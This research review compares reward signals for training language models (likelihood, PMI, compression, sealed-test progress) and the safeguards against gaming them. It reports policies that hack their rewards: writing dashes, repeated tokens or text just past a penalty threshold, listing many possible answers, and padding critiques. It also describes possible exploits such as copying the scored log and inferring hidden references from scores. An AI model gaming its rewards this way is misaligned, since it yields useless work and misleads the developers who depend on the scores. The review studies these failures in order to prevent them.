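| Reward | Runs | Best faithfulness | Later faithfulness | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p(C given O) | 1 | 2 at step 10 | 1 from step 30 | Repeated names, then digits and punctuation |
| The lower of log p(C given O) and log p(O given C) | 1 | 2 at step 10 | 1 from step 20 | Tokens that fit almost any context |
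| log p(C given O), with a fixed penalty if C is too predictable | 1 | 4 at step 30 | 1 from step 50 | Text just below the penalty's threshold |
| PMI, or log p(C given O) − log p(C) | 4 | Average of 3.0 at steps 10 and 30 | Average of 1.5 at steps 40 and 70 | Comments about the task, broken formatting |
| log p(O given C) | 1 | 4 at step 30 | Between 1 and 2 from step 40 | Text of erratic length and quality |

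### How rewarding a probable summary went wrong

The reward log p(C given O) failed within 30 steps of training, after the policy had written about 120 summaries. It had seemed the obvious choice because, in an earlier test by the same blogger, it gave a good summary a higher score than a deliberately damaged one in 44 of 48 pairs, compared with 32 of 48 for log p(O given C).

The policy first wrote plausible summaries that included invented error messages. By step 30, it was repeating the name of a class in the program, "FilteringBoundLogger". By step 90, it was writing long strings of digits, and by step 190 only dashes and quotation marks. The dashes had one of the highest rewards in the run, −0.31, compared with −1.37 for the readable text at step 10.

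The size of these rewards implies that they are averages per token. If the logarithms are natural, −1.37 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.25, and −0.31 to 0.73. A repeated dash is much easier to predict than the next word of an informative sentence. Multiplying the penalty for drift by five kept the text readable for longer, but the judge's rating was still 2.

Taking the lower of the two directions' scores was meant to stop this, since dashes should not help a model predict the log. The policy instead found fragments such as "[dir" and "@qq", which the post describes as probable in both directions. The policy also gets no reward for improving only the higher score.

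However, the figures are consistent with unstable training as well as with reward hacking. The reward should rise once a policy has found an exploit, but it fell from −1.68 at step 10 to −2.10 at step 50, while the summaries went from mediocre to useless. It exceeded its early value only at step 70, when it reached −1.36.

The third reward was still log p(C given O), but it dropped to −10 whenever a summary was too predictable without the log, which blocked strings of dashes. At step 30, the judge gave the summary 4 out of 5 and noted that it had the right file and fix. Then the policy learned to write text that was just unpredictable enough to avoid the penalty.

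### PMI slows the decline

PMI replaces the threshold with a continuous deduction, so a dash that is as probable without the log as with it now gets no reward. Li and colleagues popularised this objective in 2016 under the name "maximum mutual information". *Poirot Confronts Goodhart* notes that Li, Monroe and colleagues used it as a reward in reinforcement learning the same year. Their work was on dialogue, where models tended to give replies such as "I don't know", which fit almost any question.

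In four runs of 75 to 126 steps, training on PMI produced no gibberish or endless repetition. At steps 10 and 30, the average rating was 3.0, above the starting model's 2.1. But between steps 10 and 70, the average reward rose from 0.67 to 1.67 while the average rating halved to 1.5. The summaries drifted into remarks about the task.

The post says PMI's rating never collapsed to 1 out of 5, but this is true only of the average. At steps 40 and 70, ratings ranged from 1 to 2. If all ratings were whole numbers, an average of 1.5 means two of the four runs had fallen to 1. PMI prevented the most obvious kinds of bad text, but the judge did not find the final summaries much more faithful than the gibberish.

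### Who controls the tokens being scored

The fifth reward, log p(O given C), reverses the roles, so the scorer reads the summary and then predicts the log. GPPM and GEM work in the same direction, but they predict a reference review instead of a log.

The policy writes every token that log p(C given O) scores, so it can raise this reward by replacing informative tokens with predictable ones. Suppose a summary mentions a file name, and the scorer gives one of the name's tokens a probability of 1/50. Replacing that token with a dash that has a probability of 0.95 raises the log-probability from −3.9 to −0.05, even though the summary loses information. The same change doesn't help under log p(O given C), because the scored tokens are those of the log, which the policy can't change. The file name in the log still has to be predicted, and the dash doesn't make it more probable.

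*Poirot Confronts Goodhart* argues that log p(O given C) was therefore the only reward in the experiment that gave an honest signal. The run only partly supports this. The two checkpoints rated 1 did have the lowest rewards, −1.35 and −1.64. But the best summary, rated 4, had a lower reward (−1.05) than three summaries rated 2 (−1.02, −0.99 and −0.85).

These comparisons are also unreliable because each training step used a different log, and some logs are easier to predict than others. The earlier test avoided this problem by comparing good and bad summaries of the same log, and log p(O given C) was higher for the better summary in two thirds of the pairs.

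The policy did not improve steadily on this reward. A summary has a small effect on each of 2,048 tokens, and four summaries per step give a noisy estimate of which changes help. The post suggests larger groups, more logs per step and some supervised training on good summaries first.

It also suggests subtracting log p(O) to turn the reward into a PMI in the other direction. This would change nothing with GRPO, because all four summaries in a group describe the same log and so share the same log p(O), which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

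The same reasoning shows that the last two rewards are close in theory. Under true probabilities, PMI is the same in both directions, so the PMI reward differs from the fifth reward only by log p(O), which does not affect GRPO. With an ideal scorer and no per-token averaging, both rewards would rank any group of summaries in the same order. Their difference in training must therefore come from the scorer's errors, the averaging and chance. A policy that writes the scored tokens can learn to write text for which the scorer's estimates of p(C given O) and p(C) are wrong in its favour. When the scored tokens are a fixed log, the policy can influence the prediction only through the context.

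A policy could still game log p(O given C) by copying 256 tokens of the log, an eighth of its length, word for word. Those tokens would then be almost perfectly predictable. If each token normally has a log-probability of about −1, this would raise the average reward by about 0.12, which is a large part of the differences between checkpoints in this run. The copied passage might be of no interest to a reader. One run of about 100 steps is not enough to show how likely a policy is to discover this strategy.

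### Rewards for predicting a real chapter

Larger experiments have since used rewards in which the scored text is fixed. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models to plan the next chapter of a novel. The policy reads a summary of the story so far, descriptions of the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons about them and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model, the generator, uses the plan to write the chapter.

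The reward depends on how much the plan helps the generator to predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote. Let x be the story information, a the plan and y the real chapter. Perplexity, PPL, is 2 raised to the power of the average code length per token, and the improvement in percent is

I = 100 · (1 − PPL(y given x and a) / PPL(y given x))

Since perplexity comes from code length, this is a PMI in another form. A 2% improvement means that the plan saves about 0.03 bits per token, or 87 bits over a chapter of 3,000 tokens. Gurung and Lapata turn the improvement into a reward in steps:

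| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The low first threshold matters because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made prediction 0.06% worse on average. A policy also gains nothing from pushing the score past the 2% cap, which may have reduced the incentive to look for exploits.

Gurung and Lapata's dataset had 30 books published in or after 2024, which the models were less likely to know already. They used 22 for training and kept four for the final test. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the reward-trained models' chapters on almost all criteria to those from untrained models and from models with ordinary supervised training. The advantage was larger for science fiction and fantasy.

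This is the best evidence so far that training on an information-based reward can produce text that human readers prefer. But the readers judged the chapters, which the frozen generator wrote. The policy wrote only the plans, so a plan could be repetitive or badly written without readers penalizing it, as long as it helped the generator.

A follow-up paper, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), used a modified reward, "Contrastive Improvement", for the same task and let the policy replace parts of its written reasoning with internal vectors. On this task and a second one, finding plot holes, the policy kept 69–96% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning while its reasoning was 77–92% shorter. Much of the text that policies write under such rewards may therefore contribute little to the score.

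### Where the gain comes from

This reward's success is surprising given the data-processing inequality. The policy writes its plan from the story information x alone, so the true mutual information between plan and chapter, conditional on x, is zero. An ideal generator would predict the chapter just as well without the plan, so no plan would earn a positive score on average.

The reward works because the generator is not ideal. A small model misses many conclusions that the story information supports, for instance that a character who has just lost a son will not host a party. A plan can state these conclusions in advance. Under Xu and colleagues' guarantee, the whole average improvement counts as estimation error, but some of this error corresponds to useful reasoning.

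A plan could also raise the score without improving the plot, for example by reminding the generator to use short paragraphs or to punctuate dialogue as the author usually does. The reward cannot distinguish this from a better plot, so the comparison by human readers matters. Gurung and Lapata call the link between likelihood and quality their "key assumption".

*RLP* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary text during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. Before each prediction, the model writes a short piece of reasoning. The reward is

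log p(next token given the text and the reasoning) − log p(next token given the text)

A slowly updated copy of the model, which sees no reasoning, supplies the second term. As in the story experiment, the policy cannot choose the scored token. However, the model that predicts from the reasoning is itself in training, whereas Gurung and Lapata's scorer was frozen. The model could in principle develop a shorthand that only it can interpret, which would still improve its predictions but make the reasoning harder for people to check.

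*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a stricter reward for a similar task. The model reasons and then states its prediction, which earns 1 if it exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. The model gets no partial credit for raising the right token's probability from 1% to 30%, but the reward doesn't depend on a scorer's probabilities, so the model cannot exploit small errors in them.

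Other researchers reward text for being improbable. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a model that solves mathematics problems a bonus for improbable reasoning, based on the 100 tokens to which a frozen earlier version of the model assigns the lowest probability. A model could easily raise such a score by inserting random characters, since it writes all the scored tokens. The method therefore limits the bonus and gives it only when the final answer is correct.

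### A summariser that listed possible answers

Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cmprsr*, trained a model to shorten long prompts so that users could send fewer tokens to an expensive language model. Their task is close to the one in *Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, but they used a larger policy, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and first trained it on good examples from GPT-4.1-mini.

They initially rewarded a shortened text if another model could use it to answer questions about the original. The policy learned to output many possible answers instead of shortening the text properly. They then switched to a reward based on a summary of the original. The target model reads the shortened text and assigns a probability to each token of this summary. If m is the average log-probability, the reward is

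1 / (1 − m)

A perfectly predicted summary gets a reward of 1, one with an average of −1 gets 0.5, and one with an average of −3 gets 0.25. A second reward discourages texts that exceed the requested length.

Zakazov and colleagues do not mention any exploitation of the new reward. The model trained on it did better than existing methods at every degree of shortening they tested, both on meeting transcripts and on other kinds of text that it had not seen in training. Their tests included question-answering accuracy, which was no longer part of the reward.

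This result supports the idea that log p(O given C) failed in the blog experiment for lack of a good starting point and enough data. But Zakazov and colleagues also made the target easier. A summary is short and contains mostly important points, so a policy gains little by helping the scorer predict trivial details. They also switched from answering separate questions to reproducing a whole summary when they introduced the likelihood formula, so it is unclear how much the formula itself did to stop the policy from listing answers.

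### What surface metrics add to the comparison

Surface metrics have a mixed record as rewards. Training on ROUGE-L made Paulus and colleagues' summaries much harder to read, but training on BLEU improved Chang and colleagues' model almost as much as training on a learned reward model did.

*TACO-RL* (2024) used BLEU, ROUGE and a word-based F1 score as rewards for shortening prompts. It reports improvements of 45% on summarisation and 63% on question answering over strong baselines. The policy only chooses which parts of the prompt to keep, so it cannot game these metrics in many of the usual ways, such as adding keywords or inventing answers.

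Word-overlap metrics also differ in whether the policy controls the scored tokens. BLEU, like log p(C given O), scores text that the policy writes, and a policy can do well by writing only what is safe. Recall scores a fixed text, as log p(O given C) does.

A model can inflate its recall score even when the target is fixed. Wang and colleagues' judge did this by adding more and more points, because wrong points were not penalized. A likelihood reward has a similar weakness if the scorer can ignore irrelevant text in its context. Both the blog experiment and *Cmprsr* limited this by restricting the length of the policy's text.

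F1, which also penalises wrong points, worked better for a time. The lower of log p(C given O) and log p(O given C) is a rough counterpart to F1, yet it collapsed faster than either direction alone, probably because the two scores define a match differently. For F1, Wang and colleagues used a language model to check whether two critiques made the same point. A string such as "@qq" makes no point, but a likelihood scorer still assigns it a probability.

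Agreement with human labels would not have revealed the difference between recall and F1. When Wang and colleagues compared only the core points of each critique, the two scores had the same accuracy on the 49 labelled examples: 92% with Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting the points, 86% with GPT-5-mini and 73% with GPT-4o-mini. The blogger's earlier test was also a poor guide, since log p(C given O) was the best at spotting damaged summaries but by far the worse reward.

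### Can the rewards be ranked?

The experiments use different tasks, models, amounts of training and judges, so they don't support an overall ranking of the rewards. Only the blog experiment compares several information-based rewards under the same conditions, with only one run for most of them. It did not include BLEU, and nobody has tested the NCD in a comparable setting.

Failures are more informative here than successes. An exploit that a policy finds after 120 summaries is evidently easy to find, but if a policy improves over a few thousand prompts, a longer run might still reveal a weakness in the reward. It is therefore reasonable to rank three rewards lowest: the average log-probability of the policy's own text, recall without a penalty for wrong additions, and file size without any requirement on content.

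PMI in the same direction is probably better than log p(C given O) alone, since four runs with PMI avoided the gibberish that a single run without the subtraction produced. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the ratings ended up only half a point apart on a five-point scale. Among the information-based measures, rewards for predicting a fixed text have the most encouraging results, including one comparison by human readers. But Gurung and Lapata rewarded plans and Zakazov and colleagues rewarded shortened prompts, so neither study shows how such a reward would perform on ordinary chatbot answers, where Chang and colleagues tested BLEU.

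To find out whether any of these measures is harder to game than BLEU, researchers would have to train the same model on the same prompts and references with each reward, repeat every run several times, and continue training until human ratings start to fall. They would also need to test at least two versions of the NCD, one with an ordinary compressor and one with a language model, because a policy would probably exploit them differently.

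## Which safeguards around the measure limit gaming?

Developers can block some exploits by changing how they use a compression score, but no known safeguard makes similarity between texts safe to maximise. Compression works best as a filter against very repetitive outputs. One proof limits false gains, but only for a model's prediction error on hidden data, and it fails if the model gets too much feedback about those data. Testing on newly published text makes memorisation much harder. Combinations of compressors or references remain largely untested in training. A similarity score probably also needs a separate check of correctness.

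### Compression as a filter

ZAYA1-8B is a small reasoning model from Zyphra. In most of its reinforcement learning, it wrote up to 81,920 tokens on a math or programming problem, and a program checked the result. Such a check can reward an output that repeats itself for thousands of tokens and then happens to end correctly.

The filter in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* cancels that reward. It converts each token to its ID number, divides the output into chunks and compresses them in order with zlib. For each chunk it computes

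r = (compressed bytes − fixed overhead) / (bytes of the chunk's token IDs)

If the compression ratio r is below 0.05 for any chunk, the whole output gets a reward of zero, even if the answer is correct. Checking each chunk can catch a loop that the ratio for a long output would miss. If a tenth of the output is a loop with a ratio of 0.01 and the rest has a ratio of 0.50, the ratio for the whole is still 0.45.

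A compression measure can be much less accurate when it is used as a floor than when it is used as a target. Training keeps pushing a target score upwards, often into regions where nobody has compared it with quality, so the measure has to rank all texts correctly. With a floor, it only has to be right about the texts below the threshold, and text that compresses to a twentieth of its size is almost always bad. Above the floor, a policy gains nothing from raising or lowering the compression ratio.

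Ordinary writing scores far above this floor. The texts that Creanga and Dinu compressed had average gzip ratios above 0.5, although they measured characters instead of token IDs. One of their machine-written samples, in a child's voice, repeats one sentence pattern for each animal and its prey in a food chain. It still introduces a new word in every sentence, which is probably enough to keep its ratio above 0.05.

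The filter's settings leave gaps. Its window is only 1,024 bytes, or 256 tokens at four bytes per token ID, so a policy could repeat a 300-token paragraph forever without detection. Small changes can also get repeated text past the filter. If one altered token and the pointer after it take six bytes together, a loop that alters one token in every 25 has a ratio of 6/100, or 0.06, and passes.

Whether a policy finds such gaps depends on the rest of the reward. In the *Poirot Confronts Goodhart* experiment, the main reward favoured predictable text, so the policy moved to just beyond the penalty's threshold. ZAYA1-8B's main reward is for correct answers, which gives the policy little reason to write loops. Zyphra did not publish a comparison run without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

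### What a repetition filter misses

A compression check can miss bad text that isn't repetitive, because a fluent invented sentence compresses much like a real one. Whisper, a speech recognition system, uses a compression ratio and two other signals to decide whether to redo a transcription. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier on these three signals to detect hallucinations, which are transcribed words that nobody said. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was only 23.6%.

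The story-writing model in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that inserted stray non-English tokens would also pass a filter for endless loops, because such tokens make text harder to compress. Training the model on its own verification scores raised its repetition score only from 11.51 to 13.58, and the filter would probably miss such a small change. A different training method, which used comparisons between pairs of stories and a planned order of tasks, lowered the score to 7.52 without any compressor.

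A second threshold could remove text that hardly compresses at all. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses the gzip ratio to select artificial training data by complexity, with simple patterns at the low end and chaotic ones at the high end. Zyphra cites this work for the idea that both ends could be worth filtering, but it cancelled rewards only at the low end. It tracked gibberish separately, using the share of rarely used tokens in each output.

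Developers can also suppress loops while the model is writing, without training it on a reward. *LZ Penalty* (2025) uses the matching method behind gzip to make the model less likely to continue a repetition. This eliminated endless loops without reducing accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that a compression filter improves training comes from a different setting, where a model trains on its own texts. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, had Llama 3.1 8B write 80 long documents, selected 40, and trained the model further on those. The new model then wrote the next 80, and so on for six generations. Without a good filter, such a model repeats itself more and more.

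Mitchell selected the documents with an estimate of entropy, the average information per word:

H = n · log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

Here n is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest word sequence that starts at word i and has not occurred earlier in the document. Two or three words are usually enough to make a new sequence in a varied text, but it may take a dozen in a repetitive one, which lowers H. The calculation resembles gzip's search for earlier matches but is not limited to a 32 KB window.

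The table compares the sixth generation with a model whose 40 documents came from random selection.

| Documents kept | Different three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest H | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Least compressible with gzip | +17% | +17% | −7% |
| Fewest repeated four-word sequences | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest uncertainty in the model's own predictions | +7%, not significant | +4%, not significant | −3%, not significant |

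The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide because it became almost the same for every document after one round of training, with its standard deviation falling from 2.17 to 0.13. Training the model does not change a score calculated from the text alone.

Selecting for high entropy is closer to setting a target than a floor, and random words would score best. But the filter only chose the higher-entropy half of texts the model had already written, while training pulled the model towards repetition. Even with the filter, H had fallen to 1.43 bits per word by the sixth generation, compared with 0.79 under random selection. The texts therefore never came near the point where more entropy would make them gibberish. An LLM judge rated the filtered model's texts slightly more coherent than the unfiltered model's (2.35 against 2.20 out of 5), although the difference was not quite significant.

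Filtering improved only variety. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% with or without a filter.

### Rewarding progress on a sealed test

A more ambitious safeguard changes what the reward measures. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, reward a learning model when it gets better at predicting a fixed test set that it cannot see or influence. Let E₀ be the model's loss at the start, meaning the average code length of the correct answers in the test, and let Eₜ be the loss after step t. The reward for each step is the fall in loss:

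rₜ = Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ

If the loss rises, the reward is negative. Adding up the rewards over T steps gives

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_T₋₁ − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

When each reward is the drop in loss since the previous step, the intermediate losses cancel in the sum, leaving only the starting loss minus the final loss. If the loss goes from 5 to 4, up to 4.5 and down to 3, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the total improvement of 2. Raising the loss and then lowering it again therefore earns no extra reward.

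Code length is a suitable loss because a model's probabilities for all possible answers must add up to 1. Raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others, so a model cannot do well by treating every answer as likely. Rewarding reductions in code length also limits the reward available from random data. Encoding fair coin tosses takes at least one bit per toss on average, so a model that starts at 1.3 bits can improve by at most 0.3. By contrast, a model rewarded for large JPEG files can keep getting reward from noise.

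A real test has a limited number of questions, so the measured loss Ê differs from the true average E over all possible questions. Suppose the difference is at most Δ for every model that the learner could become. Then

Ê₀ − Ê_T ≤ (E₀ + Δ) − (E_T − Δ) = E₀ − E_T + 2Δ

The total reward can therefore overstate the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the training takes. This resembles Xu and colleagues' 2ε bound for estimated mutual information, but here a standard formula can sometimes supply the size of the error. For N models fixed in advance, n questions and a maximum loss of R, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

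Δ ≤ R · √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 models, 512 questions, a maximum loss of 4.6 and δ = 0.05, Δ is at most 0.47, so the reward could overstate progress by up to 0.94. A hundred times as many questions would cut that maximum overstatement to 0.09. But a large neural network can become so many different models that the formula may give no useful limit.

### How the guarantee fails

Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when a developer breaks the proof's assumptions. In one experiment, they replaced negative rewards with zero (clipping), so a model could alternate between a better and a worse state and collect a reward for every recovery. The clipped rewards totaled 1.42 on average while the model's true result worsened by 0.07, so the rewards overstated its progress by 1.49.

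In another, the reward measured progress on data the learner had selected. The rewards totaled about 29 or 30, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on the sealed test, so they overstated progress about fortyfold. The proof does not apply because the data change from step to step, so the intermediate losses no longer cancel.

Secrecy can also fail gradually. An attacker who saw only scores submitted 8,000 queries to a 200-question test and kept whatever scored better. The table shows how much the apparent gain exceeded the gain on fresh questions. The bound 2Δ was 1.64.

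| Scores released to the attacker | False gain | Runs above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same questions | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| A new score only after a clear improvement on the best so far | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| A single score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The false gain of 3.24 is consistent with the proof. The formula gives 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance, but the attacker chose each model in response to earlier scores, so the true Δ for the models the attacker could reach was larger. Using more questions also limited the attack, which exceeded the bound in every run with up to 800 questions and in none with 3,200 or more.

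The defences that reduced the false gain to zero also reduce the information available to a model that isn't gaming the measure. If the model improves in small steps, rounding may hide most of them, and a single score at the end provides no feedback along the way.

The sealed reward did help direct training in a further experiment. A program chose which of 32 kinds of grid puzzle a model should practise, and eight of the 32 were pure noise. When the program chose puzzles with high prediction error, 50% of the training went to noise and the model's accuracy was 33.8%. With the sealed reward, 22% went to noise and accuracy was 38.7%. Choosing puzzles at random gave 37.6% accuracy, so the gain over using no reward was small.

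### Why the proof does not cover similarity

Mittal and Gupta score a learner's predictions, and their proof does not cover similarity between texts. A student who predicts exam answers better has learned something about the subject, but a summary that becomes more similar to a reference may only have copied more of its phrases. The telescoping sum guarantees that the rewards add up to the change in the chosen score, even if that score is a poor measure of quality.

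Suppose a policy revises a draft several times and a developer rewards each revision by the change in 1 − NCD. If the developer ignores negative changes, the policy can earn reward by damaging the draft and then repairing it. Counting negative changes too prevents this, because the total reward then depends only on the first and last drafts. However, an exact copy of the reference still gets the highest score.

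### Testing on newly published text

Keeping a test secret is difficult, so an alternative is to use text that did not exist when the model was trained. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, regularly collect new fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and program code. They measure how well language models compress this text:

compression rate = 100 · (code length in bits) / (8 · original size in bytes)

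A text of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) with a code length of 480 bits has a rate of 6%, and lower rates are better. Like the sealed test, this measure evaluates a model's predictions. The model writes nothing, so it cannot improve its score with keywords, filler or predictable phrases.

The collection for July 2026 has 500 samples in each of 14 categories. Tan and colleagues tested 80 base models, which have not yet had training in following instructions. Gemma-4-31B had the best average rate, at 6.00%. Within one family, Qwen3.5, the rate fell from 8.62% for the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 6.24% for the one with 35 billion. Over all 80 models, the rate roughly follows

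3.2 · P^(−0.29) + 5.33

where P is the number of parameters in billions. This predicts about 8.5% for one billion parameters and 6.5% for 30 billion.

Models that compressed scientific papers and code better also did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings. Some of this correlation must reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better on both. The result is evidence that the two measures agree, but not that compression is hard to game, because nobody in the study tried to improve a model's compression rate by illegitimate means.

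Fresh text makes memorising the test much harder but not impossible. Tan and colleagues point out that a "new" text may be a copy of an older one, that developers do not always disclose when their training data end, and that each collection becomes less safe once it is public. New text may also come from language models, and a model may predict the output of related models unusually well.

A developer could also improve a model's average by training it on more text like the 14 categories, without necessarily making it better at anything else. The best model depends on the kind of text. For example, RWKV7-G1J-13.3B compresses English fiction better than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model (9.30% against 9.73%) but mathematics papers worse (6.13% against 5.78%).

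For a similarity reward, the equivalent safeguard is to use references written after the cutoff of the policy's original training data, as Gurung and Lapata did with recent novels. The policy then can't recite the references from memory when reward training starts. It can still copy from the prompt, and it can memorize the references during training if it sees the same prompts many times.

### Several compressors at once

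Compressors have different weaknesses, so a developer could score each candidate with several and use the lowest reward. This would block tricks that work on only one of them. For example, repeating a likely phrase nine times can raise a PPM score but barely raises a gzip score.

However, using the lowest reward removes undeserved high scores but not undeserved low ones. gzip would still give almost no reward to an exact copy of a 40 KB reference, so a policy would still get a higher reward by cutting the copy to fit gzip's window. The table applies the rule to the earlier example about medicine and alcohol.

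| Candidate | gzip | Ideal compressor | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with "not" inserted | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The dangerous copy keeps its high reward, and the paraphrase loses the benefit of the better compressor. Averaging the two would give the paraphrase 0.38, still far below the copy, because combining compressors cannot correct a mistake they all share.

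Cilibrasi and Vitanyi found that their method of sorting files into families was robust to the choice of compressor, which suggests that adding a second compressor provides little independent information. Combining compressors also would not restore the theoretical properties of the NCD for long texts, because none of the compressors that Borbely tested meets the conditions those properties require.

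Nobody appears to have trained a language model against several compressors at once. The closest test is the blog experiment that rewarded the lower of two likelihood scores, and its summaries became useless within 20 steps. Similarly, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences for image classifiers did not stop an attacker who adapted to the combination.

### Unrelated and rotating references

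Another option is to subtract the candidate's average similarity to references for other tasks from its reward. Suppose again that every reference opens with the same disclaimer, and a candidate earns 0.40 for copying it. The candidate is just as similar to the other references, so its reward falls to 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. A candidate that also matches 300 of the remaining 600 bytes in its own task's reference earns 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The subtraction also removes most of the credit for gzip's fixed overhead and for ordinary English letter frequencies.

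Subtracting a response's similarity to other references does not prevent copying from the prompt. A news article's phrases are specific to that article, so a summary made of them resembles its own reference much more than any other. The subtraction also does not penalise specific but wrong guesses. TVD-MI and its statement-level variant use this kind of contrast and withstood prepared manipulations, but there is no published test of it with an ordinary compressor or in a training run.

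Hiding the reference gives only partial protection, since compressed length leaks information about it. A developer could slow the leak for each reference by writing several per prompt and using a different one each time the prompt comes up. This is similar to Mittal and Gupta's defence of using fresh subsamples, though they tested it on prediction scores. Features common to all the references would still be easy to learn.

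The other remedy is to round the rewards. With only eight possible values, each reward reveals at most 3 bits instead of 10, so reconstructing a reference takes at least 534 scored candidates, up from the earlier minimum of 160. However, many of the 16 candidates for a prompt would tie, and a group in which all rewards are equal provides no training signal.

### A separate check of correctness

A separate correctness check can block an exploit that no choice of compressor or reference prevents, in which a model changes a decisive fact and copies everything else from the reference. If the answer about alcohol fails this check, the developer can set the reward to zero, no matter how similar the texts are.

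A correctness check alone is not enough either. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to explain whether a post broke the rules and then answer true or false. The reward depended only on the final answer. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and often had no substance. Adding a similarity reward could encourage proper explanations.

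How the developer combines the two rewards affects how easily a policy can game them. When Wang and colleagues' judge began repeating critiques to raise its similarity score, they instructed the model that measured similarity to check first for repeated arguments. This addresses that trick, but if the rewards are summed, a policy can still trade one for the other.

A gate counts similarity only if the answer passes a check, so a high similarity score can't make up for a wrong answer. Zyphra used this order in the last stage of ZAYA1-8B's training, though with a learned reward model instead of a similarity score. An answer that broke an explicit instruction got zero, and the reward model scored only the answers that passed. Even with a gate, a policy rewarded for similarity would still do best by copying the reference's wording.

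Such a gate is easiest to build for mathematics, code and tasks with known labels, where developers least need a similarity score. For summaries or advice, they would usually have to use a language model to check the facts, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.
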